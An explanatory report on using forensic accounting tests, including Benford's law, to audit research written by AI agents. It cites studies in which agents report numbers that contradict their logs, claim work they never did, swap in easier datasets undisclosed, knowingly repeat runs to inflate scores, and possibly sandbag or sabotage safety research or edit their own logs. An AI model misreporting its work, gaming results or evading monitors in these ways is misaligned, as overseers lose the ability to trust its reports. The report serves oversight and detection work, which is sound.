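# Forensic analytics and continuous auditing applied to AI-produced research

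## What are forensic analytics and continuous auditing, and why apply them to AI research?

Forensic analytics is the statistical analysis of electronic records to find signs of fraud or other manipulation. Continuous auditing means running automated audit tests on records as a business creates them, or soon after, whereas a traditional audit covers a year that has already ended. Accountants developed both methods for financial data, and use them on invoices, payrolls, expense claims and revenue. Many of the tests analyze thousands of records at once, so they can detect manipulation too slight to notice in a single record.

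AI companies have begun to face a similar problem in their own laboratories. A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments, writes code and reports results with little human help. These agents produce more work than people can read. If a small bias ran through all of it, people relying on it could reach wrong conclusions even though no single paper looked wrong.

### How an auditor looks for misstatements

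An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether its financial statements contain serious misstatements, meaning figures that are wrong enough, by accident or on purpose, that they could mislead a reader. Forensic accountants look specifically for fraud, usually after somebody already suspects it, and may have to explain to a court who did what.

Auditors use two main kinds of test. A test of details checks a single item against its underlying evidence, such as whether an invoice agrees with its purchase order, delivery note and bank payment. An analytical procedure compares a recorded figure with the figure the auditor expected. In an example from CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures*, an auditor estimates a company's interest expense for the year from its debts and their interest rates, then compares the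 estimate with the expense in the books.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its *Substantive Analytical Procedures*, an older version of the standard now numbered AS 2305, lists possible sources of an auditor's expectations, including earlier periods, budgets, typical industry profit margins and facts from outside the accounts. For example, an auditor can estimate a retail chain's sales from its floor area. The method rests on the premise that such relationships continue unless something disturbs them. The disturbance may be a misstatement, but it may also be an unusual order, a change in the business or random fluctuation.

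Comparing a total with an expected figure can reveal fraud that checking individual invoices would miss. Suppose a clerk enters 10,000 supplier invoices a year, averaging $400, and pads each by 1%, splitting the proceeds with the suppliers. An auditor who pulls fifty invoices will see nothing odd, because freight, fuel surcharges and part-filled orders already push honest invoices several percent above or below the quoted price. Over the year, the company loses $40,000. The honest deviations largely cancel across 10,000 invoices, but the padding accumulates because it always raises the price. An auditor who multiplies the quantities delivered by the contract prices and adds a good estimate of freight will expect a total near $4.00 million and find $4.04 million in the books. The PCAOB gives a similar payroll example, in which comparing total salaries with the number of staff may indicate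 unauthorized payments that tests of individual transactions would miss.

The comparison works only if the expectation is precise enough. If the auditor's freight estimate could put the expected total out by 2%, a gap of 1% means very little. Examining more invoices does not help, because the same mistaken estimate goes into all of them. The PCAOB asks for an expectation precise enough to reveal misstatements that may matter individually or in combination. It also notes that detailed expectations, by month or by location, are generally more likely to reveal a given misstatement than company-wide ones, because errors in opposite directions can offset each other in a large total.

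An expectation must also come from somewhere other than the figure under test. If the auditor predicts this year's invoice total from last year's, and the clerk padded the invoices in both years, the prediction will match the books despite the fraud. In June 2024 the PCAOB proposed to forbid a related mistake, which it calls "circular auditing". Under the draft, summarised on the board's *Substantive Analytical Procedures* project page, an auditor may not develop an expectation from the company's own amount or from information based on it.

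Even with a precise and independent expectation, an auditor can miss manipulation by people who know what the auditor will compare. Managers who can override a company's controls can make adjustments that leave the relationships among the figures looking normal. For that reason, the older PCAOB text calls analytical procedures, used alone, "not well suited to detecting fraud". When the record differs from the expectation, the auditor asks management to explain the gap, looks for other evidence that the explanation is true, and does further tests if it is not. In practice, many forensic tests therefore serve as screens, meaning tests that take little effort to run on many items and help the auditor choose which ones to examine more closely.

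### Four statistical terms

To illustrate the statistics with a smaller example, suppose a second clerk rounds amounts that end in exactly half a cent and should round up about as often as down. The clerk rounded 15 of the last 20 in the supplier's favour.

The null hypothesis is the ordinary explanation the auditor tests, in this case that the clerk has no preference and each amount was as likely to go one way as the other. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the null hypothesis is true. Here it equals the chance of getting 15 or more heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 2.1%. The calculation assumes that the clerk is honest, so the p-value is not the probability that the clerk is honest, although people often misread it that way.

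If the auditor flags every clerk who reaches 15 out of 20, the false-positive rate, which is the share of sound items that a test flags, is the same 2.1%. The auditor will therefore flag about 21 out of 1,000 honest clerks. The base rate is the share of all items that are bad, which here is the share of clerks who cheat. The auditor can't learn the base rate from the 20 roundings, but the chance that a flagged clerk cheated depends heavily on it. In a firm where almost nobody cheats, most of the flagged clerks will be honest ones who reached 15 by chance.

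### What research agents produce, and how much of it

When a research agent finishes a project, it typically leaves behind a paper or report, the code it wrote, result files with the numbers from each run, and logs of the commands it ran and the errors it encountered. The paper corresponds roughly to a company's financial statements, the result files to its ledger, and the logs to its receipts. In a well-run company, different people order, receive and pay for goods, so a false entry by one of them conflicts with the others' records. This safeguard may be missing in AI research, because a single agent may write the paper, the code and the result files.

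According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic published its figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. "Leads" is the second-highest level on a scale that the research group Epoch AI developed. At that level, a person gives a broad instruction and monitors the work, and the AI does most of the task itself. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached the top level, at which no human takes part. Anthropic based the 26% estimate on internal documents such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that the company acknowledges a risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

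About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform that month. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. A separate system reviews the transcripts afterwards and, according to Mint, flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Business Today reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged. Reading all the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would take more than 400 people working full time.

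So people already depend on automated screening. The screening in this pipeline mostly looks for dangerous or unauthorised behaviour by agents, though Anthropic says it also designed the system to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. Checking whether a few thousand individually unremarkable experiments are skewed in the same direction is a different task, closer to that of the auditor of the padded invoices. Outsiders may get the chance to do it. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed third-party evaluators with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own employees.

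### Three causes of a biased body of work

Research can be biased in one direction without any person or AI intending it. The most common cause is honest error, such as when an agent misreads a file format or lets test questions slip into the training data. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes mistakes from two worse problems, unauthorised actions and the pursuit of an unsanctioned strategy. Honest errors often don't cancel out, because thousands of agents may be copies of the same model and make the same mistake. Researchers, whether human or AI, also tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them and stop looking when it pleases them, so the errors that remain tend to favour the results they hoped for.

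Training or prompts can also encourage misreporting. If a developer rewards a model for tasks that look complete, or a prompt makes clear which result the user hopes for, the agent may present failures as successes even if it has no further aim. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

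Deliberate sabotage is the most serious of the three and, so far, the most hypothetical. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data, write research code and assess newly trained models. In the worst case it describes, these models would intentionally insert bugs or design flawed experiments to make the next generation of models less safe. According to *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covert underperformance.

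A statistical test on the results alone usually cannot distinguish these causes, because a bug, a badly chosen reward and a hostile plan can all shift an average in the same way. Each needs a different remedy (fixing the code, changing the training, or no longer using the model), so someone has to establish the cause by other means. Unlike a bug, a saboteur that knows the test can also try to stay below its threshold, much like the managers who adjust their accounts until the ratios look right.

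### Diffuse bias and concentrated sabotage

Damage to research can also be diffuse or concentrated. Diffuse bias is many small distortions across many outputs, each too small to matter or be noticed alone, while concentrated sabotage is one or a few deliberate acts that each do serious damage. In a risk report from early 2026, Anthropic treats "diffuse sandbagging" and "targeted sabotage" of safety research as separate pathways to harm. Sandbagging means deliberately working below one's ability, but diffuse bias can also arise from honest error or misreporting, with no plan behind it.

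*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a taxonomy of risky model behaviour, includes two behaviours that show what diffuse bias might look like in research. One is small systematic biases in data analysis, and the other is selective emphasis of favourable results by a model that technically reports all the data. A careful reader could find nothing to object to in such a paper, because dropping an outlier or choosing one reasonable baseline over another is often right. The pattern becomes hard to attribute to chance only across many choices, for example when 400 of 500 choices by the same agent favour the same conclusion. Aggregate statistics suit diffuse bias well because every extra output adds to the evidence.

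These methods are poorly suited to catching concentrated sabotage, especially in research. In accounting, both the records and the harm are measured in money, so a single forged invoice for $40,000 would change the yearly total as much as the clerk's 10,000 small additions, and it would also stand out in a list of the largest payments. Experiments have no such common unit. An agent could win approval for a dangerous model by falsifying one safety evaluation, which would change one number among many thousands and not visibly move any average. A test of details on the few results that matter most is a better defence against this kind of sabotage.

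A model might bias only its safety research and do everything else faithfully. Mint reported that in a sample week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. If outputs divided in the same proportion, a 1% distortion of the safety results would be a 0.06% distortion overall, and an auditor who looked only at the overall figure would probably miss it. The accountants' advice to compare by month and by location applies here too, with research topics in place of locations. Monitors that check agents one at a time can similarly miss patterns across a group. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University says current systems are particularly likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic and coordination that is visible only at the level of the group. His list also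 includes agents editing their own activity logs, which would corrupt the records an auditor needs.

This raises two questions. Can tests like those auditors use detect systematic bias in AI-produced research when the agents themselves may have written most of the records? And what can we conclude when a test raises an alarm, since sabotage, misreporting, honest error and bad luck can all trigger it?

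## What goes wrong in research that AI agents produce?

An audit test can find only problems that leave a trace in something the auditor can read. Several groups have examined agents' papers, code and logs, and have described the usual failures and where to find evidence of each.

### Papers that do not match their own records

The fullest evidence comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. This produced fifteen open problems, in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science, that an agent could tackle using only code. Nine agents each attempted all fifteen. For each problem, an agent received the original paper with its code and data, a description of the follow-up, and the criteria for success. It had internet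 access and no time limit, and the researchers relaunched it up to five times so that it could review and improve its work. It had to submit a paper, the code and the logs.

Nobody knew the answers to these problems, so the researchers and scientists wrote checklists for grading the papers. The integrity checklist covered anything that would make a submission untrustworthy whatever its findings, such as a number in the paper with no matching entry in the logs. The agents knew these rules in advance. A grading agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read each submission and answered every question on the checklist four times. An item passed if at least three of the four answers were passes, and a submission passed the integrity gate only if every item passed.

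Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed. GPT-6 Astra wrote eleven of them, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. The other six agents (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) failed on all fifteen problems.

An all-or-nothing gate can fail a mostly sound paper over one item, and this did affect the three best agents. If the pass mark were 90% of the items, those three would have 31 passes between them and the other six agents would still have none. Those six passed only 54% to 67% of the items on average, so the strictness of the gate doesn't explain why they did so much worse.

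In 90 of the 114 failing submissions, the code did something different from what the paper described. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had never done. Less often, agents developed their methods using data reserved for the final test, drew misleading comparisons, or misreported the results of the baseline (the existing method they were trying to beat). Many submissions failed in several of these ways. Only two contained hard-coded results, where the agent types a number into the code and presents it as the output of a calculation.

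Crude fabrication seems to have been more common a year earlier. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found fabricated or otherwise invalid results in about 80% of cases when a coding agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the experiments, often because its code had failed and it made up results instead. The study tested the experimental stage on only ten tasks and defined the failure more broadly, so the two figures don't measure a trend. But an auditor today can probably expect fewer made-up placeholders and more numbers that have a real source but don't match the records. A re-analysis of agent-written papers also suggests this, since most of the unsupported numbers it found were real ones attached to the wrong run.

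Lee and colleagues' counts do not separate errors that make the agent's method look better from errors that make it look worse, so they can't show whether the errors add up to diffuse bias or largely cancel out.

The missing records may trouble an auditor more than the wrong numbers, because the auditor would need them to find out whether an agent had dropped its unfavourable runs. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked adequate versions of the files that the task required, such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation, a training log for each repetition, or a list of what the agent had tried.

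The agents could have caught some of this themselves. When the researchers read the transcripts of 64 randomly chosen submissions, they found lenient self-checking in 58. In one of these, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but the program took its list of expected experiments from the launch script, so it reported 41 out of 41 complete. Four planned experiments had never started. An accountant would recognise this as circular auditing, because the program took its expectations from the same record it should have been checking.

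The grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent with the most passes, so it may have favoured its own work. It judged the integrity of each submission four times, and all four verdicts agreed for 86.5% of the 52 submissions, compared with 69.2% when Claude Opus 5.5 did the grading. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, though. The scientists made 41 judgements about whether a paper had met its goal, and all of them matched the automated verdict, but the researchers did not ask them about integrity. The exact figure of 21 is therefore less certain than the broad finding that most submissions had serious discrepancies.

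### Choices that never reach the paper

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, set traps for Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that turn a research task into a finished paper. The task was to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as accepting a string only if it contains exactly three triangles. The researchers invented the task so that the answers would not be in any model's training data.

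In one experiment, researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. A higher score would mean that something had gone wrong. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores above 97% in four of its 20 runs. In those runs it had used a small sample of the supplied data or made up an easier dataset, without looking at the test answers. Its papers sometimes did not mention the change. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither.

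The ceiling comes from outside the records under test, like an auditor's estimate of a shop's sales from its floor area. It did not reveal one of the substitutions, in which Agent Laboratory invented a dataset and scored 66% on it, below the 70% ceiling. The researchers discovered that substitution only from the logs and code. Auditors of ordinary research will rarely know a ceiling.

Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. Both systems try several candidate experiments and use an automatic scoring step to pick the best. Luo and colleagues swapped the test scores within sets of five finished candidates, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results now had the best test score. Researchers use validation data to choose between methods and are supposed to look at the test data only once, at the end. The swap would not have affected a system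 that followed this practice. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst candidate before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

Choosing which method to report by its test score inflates the result, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose five methods each score 70% on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs. If each is run once, the highest of the five scores will average about 71.2%. Readers of the paper see only that score and can't tell that four other methods were tried.

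Some of the systems' odd choices served no purpose. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) from a list of twenty, it took the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 leaned towards easy benchmarks, but only when the prompt showed the best previous score on each one. Easy benchmarks made up 47% of its choices when the prompt included those scores and 18% when it didn't. Both patterns are systematic, so a test across many projects would detect either. But taking the first four would bias the results only if the list happened to run from easy to hard, so an auditor who finds a pattern still has to work out whether it biases the conclusions.

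The researchers then tested how well an automated auditor, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of flaw. For each kind they assembled 200 projects, half of them flawed. Where a flaw was rare, they inserted it by hand and altered the logs to match. With only the paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. It caught 47% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 44% of the sound ones. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, caught 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. It improved most at detecting leakage of test data into training, which is often obvious from the code but may be invisible in the paper.

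A newer model would probably do better, but no model can recover information that a paper leaves out. The logs in this experiment were also accurate, even about the flaws the researchers had planted, but an auditor can't assume that when agents can edit their own logs.

### Real numbers chosen for luck

Newer models also report lucky results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to improve a language model after its initial training. The researchers compared the agents' methods with a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

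Both agents reported better results than that. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances at a good score. In the transcripts, both recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model partway through training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

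When an agent leaves some of its runs out of a report, an auditor could trace every reported number to a real run and find nothing wrong. The evidence is in the omitted runs, which the auditor can count only if all the runs were recorded. The same is true when an agent tries one statistical analysis after another until it gets a significant result.

A fairly good record on one set of tasks is weak evidence about how an agent will report on another. GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-highest number of integrity passes in *Into the Unknown*, but OpenAI's safety documentation mentions instances of the model "fabricating research results", according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

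### Honest mistakes and weak designs

An agent can also report everything it did and still be wrong. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, built P-Bench, a set of 425 statistical problems from economics, biology and medicine. For each problem, an agent gets a question and a dataset, chooses a statistical test, and reports a p-value and a conclusion. There are only two possible conclusions, yet OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached the right one on just 58.3% of the 222 harder problems. It also got a p-value close to the correct one on only 30.5% of them. On the easier problems, the figures were 92.9% and 64.7%. The researchers had added errors to some of the harder datasets. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, so current agents may well do better.

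In one problem, GPT-5.4 had to test whether tumours with more mutations also have a higher proportion of cancer cells in the sample. A few extreme data points made the relationship look strong. GPT-5.4 identified them, but still used ordinary linear regression and reported a highly significant result. A test based on ranks, which extreme values affect much less, finds no significant relationship. The code ran correctly and the p-value was correct for the method, so comparing the paper with its files would not reveal the error. Miao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small model they had trained for this work. Its remaining errors came mostly from the choice of statistical model and the handling of bad data, and they found none that was purely a miscalculation.

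A badly chosen test can hide a real effect as easily as it can produce a false one. A shared habit, such as using linear regression on data with a few large outliers, would therefore bias a body of work only if its errors usually went in the same direction.

Research design is even harder to check by machine. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a trial in which two agents each received the main question of an unpublished AI paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after quick tests on poor or synthetic data. Their own automated reviews had already contained many of the experts' objections, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. R&D World reported scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and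 quoted a reviewer who thought the results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices". The trial produced only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

### Where each failure leaves a trace

All these findings concern misreporting and error, and none shows hostile intent. The agents in InnovationEval came closest to deliberate deception, because they knew that their repeats would inflate the scores, but they gained only a better score on their assigned task. Nothing suggests that they wanted to mislead their developers about safety or to damage later research.

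Ordinary failures also make sabotage harder to find. When 114 of 135 papers fail an integrity check for what may be mundane reasons, a failed check is very little evidence that an agent is hostile. A test for deliberate bias would have to detect something that ordinary failures don't produce, such as errors that consistently favour one conclusion.

The table lists six failures and the trace that each one leaves. "Files" means the code, result files and logs.

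| Failure | Trace it leaves | Where the trace lies |
|---|---|---|
| Invented number | No run produced the value. Occasionally the value is impossible, for example above a known ceiling. | Files; in the paper only if the value is impossible |
| Real number attached to the wrong run | The value appears in the results, but under a different method, dataset or setting. | Files |
| Best run reported | The logs hold more runs or analyses than the paper mentions. If the logs are incomplete, reported results may cluster just on the favourable side of a threshold. | Files if they record every run; otherwise only across many projects |
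| Conclusion stronger than the data | The claimed improvement is smaller than the normal variation between runs, or the summary omits a failure that the results show. | Paper if it gives the variation and all the results; otherwise files |
| Faulty code | The code does not do what the paper describes, or the results change when someone corrects it. | Files; a bug in shared code may also shift results across many projects |
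| Weak design | The benchmark is too easy, the baseline is poor or the statistical test does not suit the data. | Paper, for an expert reader; a consistent lean in defensible choices shows only across many projects |

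## Can Benford's law reveal invented or altered numbers in AI-produced research?

When an auditor has a list of figures but no receipts, the digits themselves can give a first hint of trouble. In many kinds of data, far more numbers begin with 1 than with 9, and people who invent figures often fail to reproduce this pattern. Benford's law gives the expected frequency of each digit, and forensic accountants have used it since the 1990s to choose records for closer examination. Because the test requires only the numbers, an auditor could apply it to an agent's paper when the supporting files are inadequate, as they were for most of the submissions in *Into the Unknown*.

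### Why more numbers begin with 1 than with 9

If a company's sales grow by 10% a year, they take just over seven years to go from $1 million to $2 million, and the sales figure begins with 1 throughout that time. Going from $9 million to $10 million takes only about 13 months, because it requires growth of about 11%. As sales grow from $1 million to $10 million, the figure begins with 1 about 30% of the time and with 9 less than 5% of the time.

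A logarithmic scale makes this exact. On such a scale equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. A number between 1 and 10 begins with the digit d if it is at least d and less than d + 1. On the logarithmic scale, that stretch has length log10(d + 1) − log10(d), and the whole stretch from 1 to 10 has length 1. If the values lie evenly along the scale, the share that begins with d equals the length of its stretch:

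P(d) = log10(d + 1) − log10(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

The same holds between 10 and 100, or between 0.01 and 0.1, because multiplying a number by ten doesn't change its first digit.

The second digit can also be 0. To find how often it equals d, we add up the stretches for every possible first digit k:

P(second digit = d) = Σ log10(1 + 1/(10k + d)), for k = 1 to 9

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
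|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first digit (%) | – | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| As second digit (%) | 12.0 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

Second digits are much more even than first digits, and by the fourth digit all ten are almost equally common.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb described the pattern in 1881, after noticing that the first pages of books of logarithms wore out faster than the last. The physicist Frank Benford rediscovered it in 1938 and checked it on more than 20,000 numbers, including river areas, populations and death rates. Such data are often spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale because they result from growth or from multiplying several quantities, such as price and quantity in an invoice total. Mixing numbers from many unrelated sources has a similar effect.

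Changing the units does not affect whether a set of numbers follows Benford's law. Converting dollars to euros multiplies every amount by the same factor, which shifts all the amounts by the same distance on a logarithmic scale and leaves them as evenly spread as before.

### From digit counts to a verdict

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 invoices at a company where a manager must approve any invoice of $500 or more. The table compares the number of invoices starting with each digit with the number Benford's law predicts.

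| First digit | Invoices found | Invoices expected | Contribution to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 301.0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 170 | 176.1 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 121 | 124.9 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 142 | 96.9 | 20.98 |
| 5 | 66 | 79.2 | 2.19 |
| 6 | 62 | 66.9 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 56 | 58.0 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 49 | 51.2 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 44 | 45.8 | 0.07 |

The chi-square test combines these gaps into one number. For each digit, the auditor squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the nine results. The total here is 24.5. If the invoices were a random sample from data that followed the law exactly, the total would exceed 15.5 about 5% of the time and reach 24.5 about 0.2% of the time.

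A common alternative is the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average gap between the observed and expected shares, ignoring sign. Mark Nigrini, who established the law in forensic accounting, describes it in a 2012 textbook. For these invoices the MAD is 0.010, or one percentage point per digit. There is no mathematically derived threshold for when a MAD is too large. Horton, Krishna Kumar and Wood mention proposed cut-offs of 0.015 and 0.020 in *Detecting Academic Fraud Using Benford Law*, and the invoices would pass both.

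The tests disagree because the MAD averages one large gap with eight small ones. An auditor would notice in the table the 45 extra invoices that begin with 4 and would probably check their second digits next. If most of them begin with 49, someone may be splitting purchases to stay under the $500 limit, or the company may just sell or buy something that costs $495. The auditor can use the digits to make a short list of invoices to pull, but the verdict on fraud depends on what those invoices show.

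With large samples, chi-square flags departures too small to matter. Suppose 31.1% of a company's payments begin with 1 instead of 30.1%, and the other digits are proportionally rarer. For payments with exactly those shares, chi-square is 0.5 if there are 1,000 of them and 48 if there are 100,000. The MAD is 0.002 in both cases, because the payments are equally close to the law. Eckhartt and Ruxton (2023), in *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law*, cite simulations in which tests increasingly rejected such near-perfect data once samples exceeded about 3,000. Since no real data set follows the law exactly, almost any genuine one will fail if it is large enough.

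In *Benford's Law and Beyond*, Le and Mantelaers report another objection to the chi-square test, from the mathematician Alex Kossovsky. The test assumes a random sample from a larger population, but auditors usually test every entry in the ledger, so it is unclear what the 5% significance level refers to.

The MAD has the opposite weakness, because its cut-offs don't change with sample size. Samples of 100 numbers drawn at random from the Benford distribution have an average MAD of about 0.023, which is above both cut-offs. For samples of 1,000, the average is about 0.007. A fixed cut-off therefore flags many short lists of genuine numbers and misses real but modest distortions in long ones.

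### Data that should not follow the law

Benford's law works best when the data span several orders of magnitude (powers of ten) and include many small values and a few very large ones. It is a poor standard for numbers confined to a narrow range, such as adult heights in metres, which nearly always begin with 1 or 2 even when people measure them honestly. The law also fails for numbers that people assign, such as identification numbers, retail prices and drug doses, and for values with an imposed maximum or minimum.

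Even financial records often fail to meet these conditions. Le and Mantelaers, who work with an accounting firm in the Netherlands, started with 77 sets of financial transactions. Only 36 met their requirements of at least 5,000 entries, values spanning several orders of magnitude and no constraint on the leading digits.

After the 2020 US presidential election, some people presented the first digits of Joe Biden's precinct vote counts in Chicago and Milwaukee as evidence of fraud without first checking whether Benford's law should apply. Precincts rarely record fewer than several dozen votes or more than a few thousand, so there was no reason to expect the counts to follow the law. The political scientist Walter Mebane, who pioneered digit tests for elections, said that the first digits of precinct counts are not useful for diagnosing fraud.

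Researchers also dispute Mebane's own test, which uses second digits. In 2011 the political scientists Joseph Deckert, Mikhail Myagkov and Peter Ordeshook argued that Benford's law is a problematic and misleading indicator of election fraud. Mebane criticised their method but agreed that applying the law to elections requires many caveats. Digit tests can also miss known problems. One detected nothing wrong with Florida's 2000 presidential vote, although other evidence showed distortions affecting many votes.

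Eckhartt and Ruxton advise investigators to decide whether a data set should follow Benford's law, and to justify that decision, before testing the data. They also suggest running the same test on similar data that nobody suspects. If the unsuspected data fail too, the failure probably comes from the type of data.

### The record in accounting

In the first accounting study, Carslaw found in 1988 that managers of listed companies in New Zealand tended to round up profits that fell short of targets, as *Reliability of Financial Information from the Perspective of Benford’s Law* recounts. Rounding $1.98 million up to $2.01 million changes the second digit from 9 to 0. One company's profit can't reveal this habit, but if many companies do it, their profits will have too many zeros and too few nines as second digits. Thomas found a similar tendency in the earnings per share of US companies in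 1989.

Nigrini extended the method to detecting tax evasion in the 1990s. Horton and colleagues cite evidence that expense claims deviate from Benford's law when someone adds false claims or deletes real ones, and they report that tax authorities in many countries now use the method to look for anomalies.

A large deviation can still have an innocent cause. In one of Le and Mantelaers' data sets, far too many amounts began with 100. Of these 664 transactions, 604 were for exactly €100, mostly because the company deducted that sum from employees' pay towards company cars and paid it back to some of them. In another data set, 442 transactions were for exactly €499, the price of a product that the company sold online. An auditor examined both sets and found no fraud. The test had correctly found amounts that occurred unusually often, but the explanation was in the payment descriptions.

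Their third example matched the law as a whole, but when they divided it into small, medium and large transactions, all three groups deviated. They see this as a way to uncover hidden anomalies, but sorting by size also narrows the range of each group, so honest groups would probably deviate too. The auditor could not settle the matter in the time available. None of their data sets contained known fraud, so the study shows how auditors can follow up an alarm but doesn't measure how much fraud the method catches.

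### The record on published research

The best-known test of Benford's law on academic papers examined the work of James Hunton, an accounting professor at Bentley University in the US. In 2012 a journal retracted one of Hunton's papers after a reader questioned its implausibly large sample of 150 offices. The university concluded that Hunton had falsified data in two papers, and journals eventually retracted 37, in many cases because nobody could confirm that the data were real.

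Horton and colleagues compared the 37 retracted papers with 156 others that used similar methods and appeared in the same journals, nearly always in the same year. They collected the first digits of the reported statistics, leaving out averages from surveys with fixed scales, such as 1 to 5, because those can't follow the law. The average MAD was 0.0221 for the retracted papers and 0.0148 for the others. Hunton's median retracted paper contained about 265 usable digits, and lists of that length drawn at random from the Benford distribution would have an average MAD of about 0.014. The comparison papers were therefore about as close to the law as their length allowed, which suggests that honest accounting statistics tend to follow it.

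Two partly retracted papers by other researchers strengthen the case. Each included a section based on data that Hunton had supplied. Removing those sections lowered the papers' MADs by about 33% and 25%, even though shorter lists of numbers normally have higher MADs.

The test was much worse at judging individual papers. With a cut-off of 0.020, it flagged 19 of the 37 retracted papers and 29 of the 156 comparison papers. It therefore missed almost half of the retracted papers, and most of the papers it flagged were ones nobody had questioned. Horton and colleagues also predicted each paper's MAD from features such as its length, method and journal. The actual MAD exceeded the prediction for 27 of the 37 retracted papers, but it would also do so for roughly half of all sound papers.

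The results were weaker for four other researchers with retracted work, including the social psychologist Diederik Stapel. After adjustment for other differences, their 45 usable papers had an average MAD about 12% higher than that of comparable papers, but the gap was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Regression estimates how strongly one quantity depends on others, and its estimates are called coefficients. The digits in the four researchers' regression results did not differ from those in sound papers.

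Diekmann (2007) had already given a reason for caution about such results in *Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data*, which compared coefficients published in a sociology journal with ones that students had made up on request. The published coefficients roughly followed the law, but in the invented ones, too, each first digit from 1 to 9 was less common than the one before. The students' later digits fitted the law less well. People evidently have some sense of what a plausible coefficient looks like, and this influences their choice of first digit more than their choice of later ones.

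Eckhartt and Ruxton are more optimistic. They tested data from two retracted papers on spider behaviour and three unretracted papers on other animals. All the measurements were times, such as how long an animal took to leave a shelter. Such times vary widely, but researchers usually stop timing at some maximum, so Eckhartt and Ruxton left out all the values at that limit. For second digits, where the chi-square test flags values above 17, the retracted data scored 83 and 61 and the rest scored between 9 and 16. For first digits, the chi-square test also flagged one of the three unretracted data sets. A simpler test, which compares only the average digit with the expected average, flagged both retracted data sets and none of the others.

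Five data sets are too few to establish an error rate. The retracted sets had 1,063 and 1,436 values, while the others had 106 to 316, and the larger size made them easier to flag. Size can't explain the whole difference, because the first digits in the retracted sets also deviated more in proportion to the number of values. The fault in the retracted data was unexplained duplication, and a direct search for repeated values would probably have found it.

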